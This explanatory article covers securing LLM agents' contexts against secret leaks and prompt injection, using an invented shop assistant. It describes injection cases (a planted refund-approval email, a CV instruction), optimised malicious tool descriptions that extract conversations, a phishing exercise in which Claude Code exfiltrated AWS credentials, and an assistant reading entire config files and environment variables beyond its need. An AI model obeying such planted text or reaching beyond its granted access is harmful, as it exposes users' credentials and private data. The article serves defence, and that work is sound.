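# Keeping secrets and other users' data out of a language model's context, and limiting what a manipulated model can reach

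## What is in a model's context, and who can write to it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. A model's context is all the text it receives for one response. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it more technically as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The person who types a question usually supplies only a small share of the context. The rest is standing instructions, earlier conversation, documents found by a search, notes from past sessions and the output of other programs.

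Anything in a model's context can appear in its output, either in an answer to a user or in a command to another program. An organisation that deploys a model therefore has to know whose data the context holds and who could have written the text in it.

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles customer support emails. Each morning, an employee sends it a short message asking it to work through the inbox. The assistant can use four functions, which fetch an email, look up an order, refund a payment and send a reply. These functions use two credentials, meaning passwords or keys that give their holder access to a system. One gives access to the entire order database, and the other allows refunds of any payment the shop has taken. Customers can also type to the same assistant directly in a chat on the shop's website.

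The shop is invented, but security researchers use similar examples. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a furniture retailer's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead.

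### One turn of the agent loop

A model on its own only emits text. To fetch an email or move money, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around it that builds the context, executes requests and applies permissions. An agent is a language model that can request actions and that a harness runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's assistant would work in much the same way.

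The harness gathers the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the four functions and the employee's message, and sends them to the model. The model produces tokens that form either a reply to the employee or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. For example, a tool call might fetch the next email. The harness runs the function, appends the email's text to everything it sent before, and sends the longer text back to the model. The model may then request the order mentioned in the email. The harness looks it up, appends the record and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the employee instead of a tool call, which ends the turn.

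Within a turn, the text keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and each new turn starts from the history of earlier turns. An email that arrived at the second step is still in the prompt when the model decides on a refund at the tenth. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when the text grows past a set length.

The model does not execute tool calls itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tool call is a sequence of tokens like any other, with a structure that lets the application recognise it. The application then decides whether to carry it out, so it can refuse a refund regardless of why the model requested it.

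### The parts of a context and their authors

| Part of the context | In the shop's assistant | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's rules on tone, returns and refunds | The shop, and sometimes the company that serves the model |
| Tool definitions | Names and descriptions of the four functions | Whoever runs the software behind each tool |
| User message | The employee's request, or a customer's chat message | That person, and the author of anything they paste in |
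| Retrieved documents | Return policy, assembly guides, product pages | Staff, and the public if the search covers reviews |
| Memory | Notes that the harness saved from earlier cases | The model, and through it anyone whose text it processed then |
| Tool results | Emails and order records | Anyone who can send an email or fill in an order form |

The shop may not control all the tool definitions in its assistant's context. Costa and colleagues count tool definitions as trusted in their analysis, along with system and user messages. That assumption is sound for four functions that the shop wrote itself. But a harness can also take definitions from outside servers, and Bolin notes that those servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. If the shop adds a parcel tracker that a delivery firm runs, it is trusting that firm to write into its assistant's context. Codex's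 sandbox restricts what its own command-line tool can touch but does not cover such outside tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

The risk from retrieved documents depends largely on what the search covers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate it as low for their furniture retailer if the search excludes product reviews, because employees wrote everything else and the company could presumably identify any who planted something. They add that a large knowledge base may still deserve automatic screening, because nobody can check it fully by hand.

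Tool results vary more in confidentiality and trust than any other part of the context. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a company database, whose results are confidential and trusted, with a search of the public web, whose results are public and untrusted. The shop's order records are confidential because they hold names and addresses, but they are only partly trusted because the customer typed the delivery note. The note is untrusted content, which is text that someone other than the operator (here the shop) or the current user could have written or altered. The emails that the assistant fetches for the employee are entirely untrusted content.

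### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes any of this, software joins the parts into a single string and converts it into tokens. The rows in the table are then separated only by role markers, tags within the string that show where a system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins and ends. Developers train models to give these roles different weight. Bolin lists the roles in Codex's initial prompt as system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", in which the model should prioritise each instruction according to its authority level.

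Databases can separate instructions from data more strictly than role markers do. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a programmer can write a query with slots for a visitor's input, so that the database never executes that input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models have no equivalent. A model receives instructions and data as one text and predicts the next token from it. Role markers are part of that text, so they can make some continuations more likely but cannot rule any out.

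Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect the internal activations of four openly available models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside the tags for tool output. The classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the words came from a user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool, so the style of the text affected the result more than its tag did. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

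Tests show that the markers affect models' behaviour, but the size of the effect varies enormously between models. In early 2025 it was fairly small. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models conflicting system and user instructions. Even when the prompt stated which had priority, the best performer on simple instructions, GPT-4o, followed the right one 63.8% of the time. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran a different and larger set of tests on 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over a conflicting instruction in a tool result in 69.6%. Results for tool-result conflicts ranged from 5.4% for one version of Qwen 3 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

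Some of the scenarios resemble the shop. In one, a simulated agent handles support tickets, and one ticket contains an instruction to disclose the details of another. On average, the models resisted this instruction in 86.8% of cases. McCauley and colleagues also added a detailed warning about such instructions to the system prompt, which raised average resistance across all the tool-result tests from 63.4% to 76.2% but did not change the least resistant model's rate.

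The perfect score is good evidence that a well-trained model can ignore many planted instructions. It doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore all of them, because the benchmark builds its scenarios from fixed templates, while an attacker can reword a message until something works. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks and don't reliably track where text came from. The benchmark doesn't show whether this is true of Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the four models they probed. Either way, role markers can't give a shop certainty about its refunds.

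### Confidentiality and integrity

Computer security has long separated two properties of data. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to read something can read it. Integrity means that only the people entitled to write or alter something could have done so. Costa and colleagues turn both into sets that software can attach to a piece of data: its authorised readers and its possible writers. When a program derives something new from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the sets combine like this:

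- readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
- writers(*x* with *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

A person may read the result only if they may read both inputs, and anyone who could have written either input could have influenced the result.

Suppose the assistant has handled emails from two customers, Ana and Ben, and its context now holds both their orders. Each customer is allowed to read only their own order, while the staff are allowed to read both, so only the staff should see text that draws on both orders. The shop, Ana and Ben could all have written part of the context. If the assistant writes to Ana, the reply may contain Ben's address, and Ben's email may have shaped what it tells her. Adding a document to a context can never expand the set of people allowed to read text that draws on all of it, or shrink the set of people who could have written part of it.

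The calculation is cautious. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output which parts of the context went into it, so Costa and colleagues' basic scheme treats every response as derived from everything the model received. If Ben's order is in the context, a reply to Ana is treated as derived from it, even though the reply might not have used it.

Data that the recipient should not read can enter the context, which risks a confidentiality failure. Text that the model should not obey can also enter it, which is an integrity failure. Either can happen without the other. The assistant may paste Ben's address into Ana's reply by mistake, without any attacker, and Costa and colleagues point out that models make such errors even when all the data is trustworthy. An email that tricks the assistant into issuing an undeserved refund costs the shop money but reveals no data. In the worst case, an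 email makes the assistant send Ben's record to a stranger, which requires both failures in the same context.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text in a model's context that makes it do something its operator or user did not ask for. The term dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form field.

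In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. A customer using the shop's website chat words a message so that the assistant returns somebody else's order, a risk that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for a poorly built retail chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants text in something it will process for another person. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. At the shop, the employee asks the assistant to work through the inbox, where one sender has included a sentence telling the assistant that a manager has already approved their refund.

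Sources differ on whether they treat the user as a possible attacker, which matters when comparing claims about defences. OpenAI defines prompt injection as instructions in external content, which excludes attacks by the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for attacks by users and attacks through external content. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trustworthy, so their guarantees protect an employee from malicious emails but not a shop from a dishonest customer.

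A context is poisoned if it contains a prompt injection, whether or not the model has obeyed it. The harness usually cannot detect the injection, because the text may read like any other business email. If some of that text passes into the assistant's memory, it can remain after the session ends.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it lends its authority to someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's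 billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. It wrote its statistics on the company's authority and its debugging output on the user's, but it could not specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file. Checking file names did not solve the problem, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one in SYSX and some users had good reason to write there. He preferred a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without the right to overwrite the billing file would have had no capability for it to give.

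The shop's assistant is in a similar position to that compiler. The shop lets it issue refunds, and it does so largely based on what customers write. When an email leads it to refund an order that arrived intact, the payment provider receives a request with a valid key and pays, even though the sender could not have made that request alone.

The two cases differ in how they can be fixed. Hardy's colleagues could change the system so that the compiler declared whose authority it was using for each file, and it would do so every time because it was ordinary code. A language model receives the shop's rules and the customer's wishes in one sequence of tokens, and a request for a refund looks the same whichever of them prompted it. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fix the flaw the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He recommends that developers focus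 on safeguards outside the model that limit what its tool calls can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

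## What can happen to a secret once it is in the context?

When the shop's assistant requests a refund, the refund function sends the payment provider an API key, a string of characters that authorizes the shop's refunds. The function holds the key, so the model doesn't need to see it. But suppose refunds were failing, and a developer made the function print everything it sent, including the key, to find out why. She fixed the problem but forgot to remove the line that prints. The harness gives the model whatever a function prints, so the next refund puts the key into the context.

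Nobody notices, because the refund goes through and the model doesn't mention the key. But the harness resends the growing context with every call to the model, so in a turn of ten calls, a key that arrives with the second tool result is sent eight times.

### How secrets get in

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that forgotten debugging lines caused most of the accidental leaks they found. A skill is a package that a user installs to equip an agent for a task. It contains written instructions, which the harness puts into the context, and usually scripts that the agent can run. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on the public marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026.

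The researchers used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 skills that might mishandle a credential. They ran each one in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and supplied fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three more times with an instruction planted in the outside content it processed, such as a web page telling the model to output the API key. Of these skills, 1,427 behaved suspiciously at least once. Three reviewers then compared what each one did with its documentation, because a skill may legitimately send a key to the service it was written for.

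Confirmed leaks affected 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues among them. Eighty-three of these skills were malicious. The other 437 were careless and accounted for 1,371 of the issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) exposed information through printed messages and similar output. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the token that opened the user's account and the token for renewing that access. In the sandbox, planted text was enough to extract both tokens from the model. Programmers often print a value to check it, and on their own machines the output usually goes no further than the screen, but an agent's harness captures that output and adds it to the context.

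The paper's abstract describes 89.6% of leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but the figure is a share of skills. Of the 520 skills, 466 leaked through at least one channel while running, and the other 54 only had credentials written into their published files. Chen and colleagues say these leaks occur in normal use, but in their own sandbox tests, 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because they leaked when someone had planted an instruction. The credentials were also fake, so the study shows how many skills can leak credentials but not how many real keys anyone has stolen that way.

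Keys also enter contexts because developers write them there. In 107 of the careless skills, the researchers found credentials in the code, documentation or configuration files. A key in a skill's written instructions enters the context whenever the harness loads that skill. If a developer puts a key in the system prompt so that the model can copy it into tool calls, the key is in the context of every conversation. The developer can add an order never to reveal the key, but that order is more text in the context, and other text may outweigh it. Users also paste in secrets, for instance when they ask why a script fails and include the password it contains.

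A coding agent can also fetch secrets that nobody meant to give it. Programmers commonly keep credentials in a configuration file or in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a security company. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a configuration file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other internal systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it then worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead.

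This account comes from the vendor, NordLayer, which has an interest in the story because it found the incident with a monitoring product called AI Scout. But nothing in the account requires the assistant to have behaved unusually. The assistant needed one credential from a file that contained several.

Chen and colleagues call the underlying condition ambient authority, a term from the research on capabilities that grew out of problems like Hardy's. A skill that runs on the user's machine can read whatever the surrounding program can read, without separate approval for each credential. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) published a list of precautions that includes not exposing home directories, cloud credentials or SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) to the environment where an agent runs.

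### Where the key goes next

The shop's payment key can now travel along several paths at once.

| Where the key goes | Who can read it there | Can the shop get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | Authorised staff, and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems | Only by asking the provider to delete it |
| Intermediaries that route the request | Every company on the route | Only by asking each of them, if the shop knows who they are |
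| The harness's own traces | The shop's developers and any monitoring firm they use | Yes, if they find every copy and backup |
| Saved memory | The model in later sessions, and people who can question it then | Yes, if someone searches the notes |
| Arguments of a tool call | Whoever runs the tool | Not from an outside tool |
| The model's answer | The recipient, and anyone they forward it to | No |

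Encryption protects the request while it crosses the network, but the company receiving it has to decrypt it to run the model. What happens to the text afterwards depends on that company. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, providers commonly store prompts and responses for purposes such as training and abuse monitoring, and may keep them for days, for months or indefinitely.

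Many requests pass through another company before reaching the one that hosts the model. A router accepts requests in one format and forwards each to one of many companies that host models, so a developer needs only one account. Under its terms, Ramp's *Router* records model inputs, outputs and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. A customer can turn recording off, but this doesn't delete existing records, and the model provider's own retention rules apply separately. If the shop used such a router and found the debugging line after a month, the router would still have that month's copies after the shop turned recording off.

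Developers looking for cheap or free model access may not know who handles their requests. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes an informal network of resellers, identity brokers and routers that supplies American models to developers in mainland China. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes a decoy model server that was listed in directories of free services and then received a real coding agent's session. The request contained the conversation history, file listings, directory paths and a list of the functions the agent could run on the developer's machine. The decoy's operator did not use this information. A hostile operator could have read any secrets in the context and written the reply, including tool calls for the developer's harness to execute.

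Attackers target honest intermediaries because many credentials pass through them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on decoys that imitated such systems, including LiteLLM, which relays requests to different models. The attackers' techniques included stealing credentials from a running program's memory, which settings for stored logs do not protect.

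The shop also makes its own copies of the key. Developers record an agent's steps so they can work out later why it did something, and a complete trace includes the tool result with the key in it. Far more people may be able to read those traces than the shop would trust with its payment key. Outsiders may be able to read them too if someone misconfigures the storage. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs containing users' prompts and the tokens that kept those users logged in. It stored only two to seven days of logs at a time, but it may have been open for months, so someone who kept returning could have collected far more than a week's worth.

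The key can also reach later sessions through the assistant's memory. According to *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents store summaries of past interactions, among other things, in files or databases and load them again for new tasks. If the assistant saves a note on how it fixed a failed refund and copies the printed request into it, the key will return to the context whenever the harness retrieves that note, even if the original conversation has been deleted.

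### Tools that ask for too much

A tool call sends its arguments to whoever runs the tool. The model writes those arguments, using the tool's description to decide what to include. Jia and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious tool can forward anything it receives, but it normally has no access to the conversation, so the attacker needs the model to choose the tool and pass it the conversation as input.

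Their method automatically writes a tool name and description that achieve this. One language model proposes candidates, and the researchers test each one on a real agent with a simulated user's context. The proposing model gets a higher reward when the agent picks the tool and when the arguments the agent passes match that context more closely. Over many rounds, the model learns to write descriptions that present the user's information as something the tool needs to work correctly. The descriptions contain no explicit instruction to steal anything, and a person reading one might notice only that the tool is slightly demanding.

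The attack extracted users' prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. It still worked when victims' contexts differed substantially from the simulated ones, and when their agents ran on a different model from the one used to train the attack. Screening tool descriptions for malicious text did not protect users sufficiently. Training models to resist malicious tools did not either, and it often made them worse at choosing ordinary tools.

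A key that the harness has added to the conversation would be part of the history that such a tool collects, although Jia and colleagues did not target credentials. File permissions wouldn't help, since the tool never opens a file. The attack requires the user to install the malicious tool, and the tool's code must then send the data out. In the shop's case, the delivery firm's parcel tracker would already meet both conditions. The tracker needs only a parcel number, so the shop could have its harness reject a call that contains anything else.

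### The Dragos experiment

Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. They were canary tokens, decoy credentials that alert their owner when somebody tries them. Security researchers have long left such tokens where thieves look. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes planting some in configuration files on decoy web servers.

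Moore put bait secrets in prompts, including unique web addresses, fake logins and keys for accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that he sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so that any later use identified the request it came from. He also studied error messages and image downloads to work out which companies a request had passed through. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that he mapped roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system that the researchers couldn't identify.

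The results pointed to break-ins at three or more companies that host models. In the most serious case, attackers obtained about 200 AWS keys, tried some within hours, and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. According to UA.News, they searched the accounts for stored files and more credentials, tried to activate AI models there, and added their own users to maintain access. In some cases, attackers obtained the key even though the provider had rejected the request before any model ran, so Moore concluded that they were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems.

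Other secrets leaked without a break-in. Cybernews reports that several resellers on one marketplace for model access could view and keep customers' prompts using standard logging functions. Moore identified them by sending identical requests containing bait to the same model through different resellers and checking which routes led to someone using the bait.

Moore also found that systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests he sent to its models from July to October. The proportion was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent a provider from storing prompts and responses. The setting didn't necessarily cause the higher proportion, because the marked requests may have taken different routes. American hosting companies resold some of the laboratory's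 models, and requests sent through them led to the same kind of visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) describes one link that somebody in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several other devices opened later.

OpenRouter, a large router through which Moore had sent prompts, then removed three hosting companies. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which a host offers a particular model, until they pass new checks. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that some withdrawals were precautionary and that OpenRouter denies any breach of its own systems. The magazine says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed companies, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*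 identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

ENTER.CO summarises the cause of the incident that each of those three companies disclosed. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, which let an outsider download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July. Those prompts may have contained other people's credentials. In October, an attacker broke into a Phala server that was handling live requests. Novita had misconfigured its routing and forwarded some requests to MiniMax, the company that developed the model, from 28 May to 11 November.

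The experiment shows that these leaks happen, but it provides much less evidence about any single provider. A canary raises an alarm only if someone uses it. If a provider's canaries raised none, the provider may have protected them or stored them for years, or an employee may have read them without using the key. When a secret passes through a router, a reseller and a host, its use doesn't by itself show which of them leaked it, although Moore's comparisons between routes narrow the possibilities. A visit to a web address may also come from a program that automatically opens every link it finds. Even with nearly two million prompts, the experiment doesn't give the leak rate for an ordinary customer, because Moore chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each. A shop with a direct contract with one large provider therefore can't estimate its own risk from these results.

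### Replacing the key

The owner of a key can cancel it, which isn't possible with most other secrets. If the shop tells its payment provider to revoke the key and issue another, every copy of the old key stops working at once, including copies the shop doesn't know about. This makes revoking the key far more effective than trying to delete it from logs.

To do this, the shop has to know about the leak. The debugging line raises no alarm, and the assistant in NordLayer's case read its configuration file for three weeks, but the thieves in the Dragos experiment needed only hours. The shop might first see the theft as a series of refunds that carry its valid key and look like its own requests.

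A leaked key can keep working after its owner has been warned. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in public code. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for exposed secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have been built for work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. This key leaked through a code repository, but one leaked from a model's context would need the same remedy.

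Removing the visible copy of a secret can make people wrongly think the problem is solved. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers deleted most of the credentials they had written into skills, but more than 50 independent copies of those skills still contained them. The shop could make a related mistake by replacing its payment key but leaving the debugging line in place. The next refund would then put the new key into the context.

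### Private records

The order record that the assistant looks up before a refund follows the same paths as the key. It contains Ana's name, her address and what she bought, which the shop cannot replace as it could a leaked key. If the record reaches a stranger, that person will still know where she lives even if the shop apologises, tightens its settings and asks companies to delete their copies.

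Misuse of personal data is also harder to detect. A thief has to present a stolen key to the service it belongs to, and that service can log the attempt, which is why canary tokens work. Someone who learns Ana's address can visit it, sell it or write her a convincing fraudulent letter without contacting any system the shop monitors. The Dragos baits could reveal that somebody had read a prompt only because they contained something a thief would try to use. If the prompts had held only customer records, the same thefts might have gone unnoticed.

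Some conversations contain far more sensitive information than a delivery address. Harrison Dupré reports in *Naughty AIs Are Spilling Their Users' Super Personal Chats* that the security firm UpGuard examined 400 exposed services built on llama.cpp, open-source software for running language models. UpGuard traced leaking prompts to 117 internet addresses. In 24 hours, it collected nearly 1,000 conversations, some of them sexually explicit exchanges with role-playing chatbots. Closing the servers stops further leaks but can't recover conversations that someone has already copied.

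This changes which data the shop should worry about most. The payment key can move money, so it is probably the most dangerous item in the context during the hours before anyone cancels it. Over a longer period, the customer records do more lasting damage. The developer can also correct the mistake that let the key in, but the assistant needs customers' order records to do its work and will load them every day.

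### Zero-retention contracts and secret filters

The shop may already have a contract that forbids the model provider to store prompts, and a filter that removes credentials from requests before they leave. Both measures are worth having. A thief downloaded Together AI's samples, but a provider that stores no prompts has no such archive to steal. A filter that recognised AWS keys could have removed many of Moore's baits before any outside company saw them.

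A contract covers the companies that signed it. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If a router passes the request to a reseller and the reseller passes it to a host, the customer depends on the router and reseller to forward the restriction and on the reseller and host to honour it. Novita's misrouting shows that this can fail without ill intent. Customers can involve fewer companies, and Moore recommends dealing directly with a major provider or specifying which hosts a router may use.

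A zero-retention agreement limits what the model provider stores, but even if the provider honors it, attackers can copy requests as they arrive, before they would be stored. The keys stolen from rejected requests are the clearest evidence of this. The agreement also does not affect the shop's own traces, the assistant's memory, the arguments the assistant sends to a parcel tracker or the email it writes to a customer.

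Running the model on the organisation's own machines, as Moore prefers, removes the outside companies from the model's side of the process, but data would still leave through tools and emails. The shop is also then responsible for securing the server, and UpGuard's findings show what can leak from an exposed one.

Secret filters can miss secrets because most of them look for known formats, such as the fixed prefix that many services put at the start of their keys. A filter that checks for the payment provider's prefix would probably catch the shop's key, but would likely miss a password that an employee made up or a key that a program has encoded in another form. One of the skills that Chen and colleagues found contained a secret in Base64, a common encoding that makes any data look like a run of ordinary letters and digits.

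Broader patterns catch more secrets but also flag more harmless text. Chen and colleagues began their study by searching for key prefixes and general words such as "token" and "credential". This flagged 8,679 of the 17,022 skills, just over half, but the researchers eventually confirmed leaks in 520. They could accept many false alarms because the search was the first step of a long process. A filter in a working system has to decide immediately, and each false alarm removes text the model may have needed.

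Where the filter runs matters as much as which patterns it looks for. A router's filter runs after the router has received the text. A filter that checks requests as they leave the shop protects the model provider's logs, but the harness may already have written the key into its own traces. The best place for the filter is between the refund function and the context, so that the harness checks the printed output before adding it to the context, saving it or sending it anywhere. The shop would still want to check tool calls and replies, since a secret could have entered by another route.

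No filter of this kind can fully protect private records. An address has no telltale prefix, and Network Security Magazine warns that scrubbing known key formats won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. Better recognition would help only up to a point, because if the filter removes Ana's address, the assistant can't tell her where her parcel is going. The shop can load fewer records, and only the fields needed for a request, but some personal data has to stay. The payment key can be kept out of the context because the assistant doesn't need to see it to issue a refund. A credential broker, a component outside the model, can add the key once the harness has approved the request.

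## How can an agent use a credential without seeing it?

The shop's assistant can choose which order to refund and the amount, while the refund function supplies the payment key. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post from Auth0, which sells login software, recommends splitting every action this way, so that the model decides what to do and ordinary code fetches the credential and carries out the action.

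When a tool's function reads the key itself, the developer also doesn't need to put the key in the system prompt for the model to copy. Auth0 gives the example of an assistant that sends notifications to phones. The developer removes the key from the tool's arguments, and the function reads it after the model has made its call. The model supplies only the device and the message.

The shop's refund function already worked this way, but a forgotten debugging line still leaked the key. Agents that write and run their own code are even harder to protect, because a single command can print every environment variable on the machine, including any key stored there, into the context. A credential broker holds the key where generated code can't reach it, and adds it to a request only after the request has left the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs.

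### A request through a broker

*Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the software company ZenML, builds a small broker that readers can run on a laptop. One container runs the agent's commands, a second runs a proxy (a program that relays network requests), and a third imitates a private wiki that answers only requests with a valid token.

The agent runs a command that requests a page from the wiki without including the wiki token. A setting in the agent's container routes the request to the proxy, along with a temporary token that identifies this run and works only with the proxy. The proxy finds the wiki's address in its list, adds a header (a labelled line at the top of a web request) containing the real token, and forwards the request. The wiki returns the page, and the proxy passes it to the agent. Searching the container's environment for the wiki token during this process prints nothing.

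ZenML's proxy adds the token to every request to the wiki, whatever the page or action. ZenML acknowledges that this prevents theft of the token but doesn't control how the agent uses it, and recommends that real systems also restrict paths and methods (whether a request reads, writes or deletes).

Other brokers do check the operation. In cloud sessions of Claude Code, the git program, which transfers code to and from GitHub, has only a limited credential. Anthropic's proxy verifies this credential and swaps it for the user's real GitHub token. The proxy refuses API requests for repositories the user hasn't attached to the session and refuses to delete branches. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so the user has to protect important branches on GitHub. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a policy that lets an agent read but not write through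 GitHub's API. When the agent tried to write a file, the proxy blocked the request regardless of the token's permissions.

Many command-line programs won't start without a key. A broker can give them a placeholder, a meaningless string that it replaces with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (philschmid, 2026) gives GitHub's command-line program the word "dummy" as its token in an example for Google's Gemini agents. OpenAI offers the same arrangement for the sandboxes it hosts, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for agents that run on a user's own computer.

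Placeholders don't work when a program has to calculate something from the key. AWS, for instance, requires a signature computed from the request and the key, and one computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the model a function that performs the whole operation. Docker keeps SSH keys in a program on the user's computer. Code in the sandbox can request signatures from that program but can't read or copy the keys.

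### What an attacker gains

The table compares four places for a key, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

| Arrangement | What the attacker gains | What ends the attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the context | The key, which the model can repeat in any reply or tool call | Revoking the key |
| Key in the sandbox's environment | The key, once the agent runs a command to read it | Revoking the key |
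| Short-lived token that the agent fetches | A token that may work from the attacker's own machine | Expiry, unless the agent can fetch another |
| Key held by a broker | Any request that the broker permits, made through the agent | Ending the session |

Moving a key from the context to a file or variable that the agent can read adds little protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told the agent to read the employee's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The employee had entered the instructions, so the model had no obvious reason to distrust them, and the exercise doesn't measure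 how often an instruction planted in an email would succeed.

A short-lived token, such as one that expires after ten minutes, is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But an attacker who has automated the theft can use it immediately. The agent also needs some way to prove that it may fetch a token, and an attacker who controls the agent can keep fetching new ones.

With a broker, the attacker never obtains anything that works outside the agent's session. Every request must go through that session, where the broker can refuse or record it, and ending the session cuts the attacker off. The attacker can still do a lot of harm before then if the broker permits harmful requests.

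### Ignore files and instructions to the model

Developers often try to protect credentials with an ignore file, a list of files that a coding agent should not open. Auth0 says that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI each have one, and recommends using them but not treating them as a security boundary. An ignore file affects only the files that the agent itself opens, so it has no effect if the developer's code puts a key in the system prompt. It also wouldn't have covered the environment variables that NordLayer's coding assistant retrieved when the configuration file was missing.

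Instructions such as "never reveal this token" are weaker still, because other text in the context may outweigh them. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* tells customers that "model behavior is not a security control" and warns that an agent may try another route after a website blocks its request.

Instructions and ignore files can still prevent accidents, such as an agent opening a credentials file while it explores a project. Stopping an attacker requires restrictions that hold whatever the model outputs. Anthropic names two that would have worked in the phishing exercise: a sandbox that can't open the credentials file, and network controls that block the outgoing request.

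### Anthropic's Managed Agents

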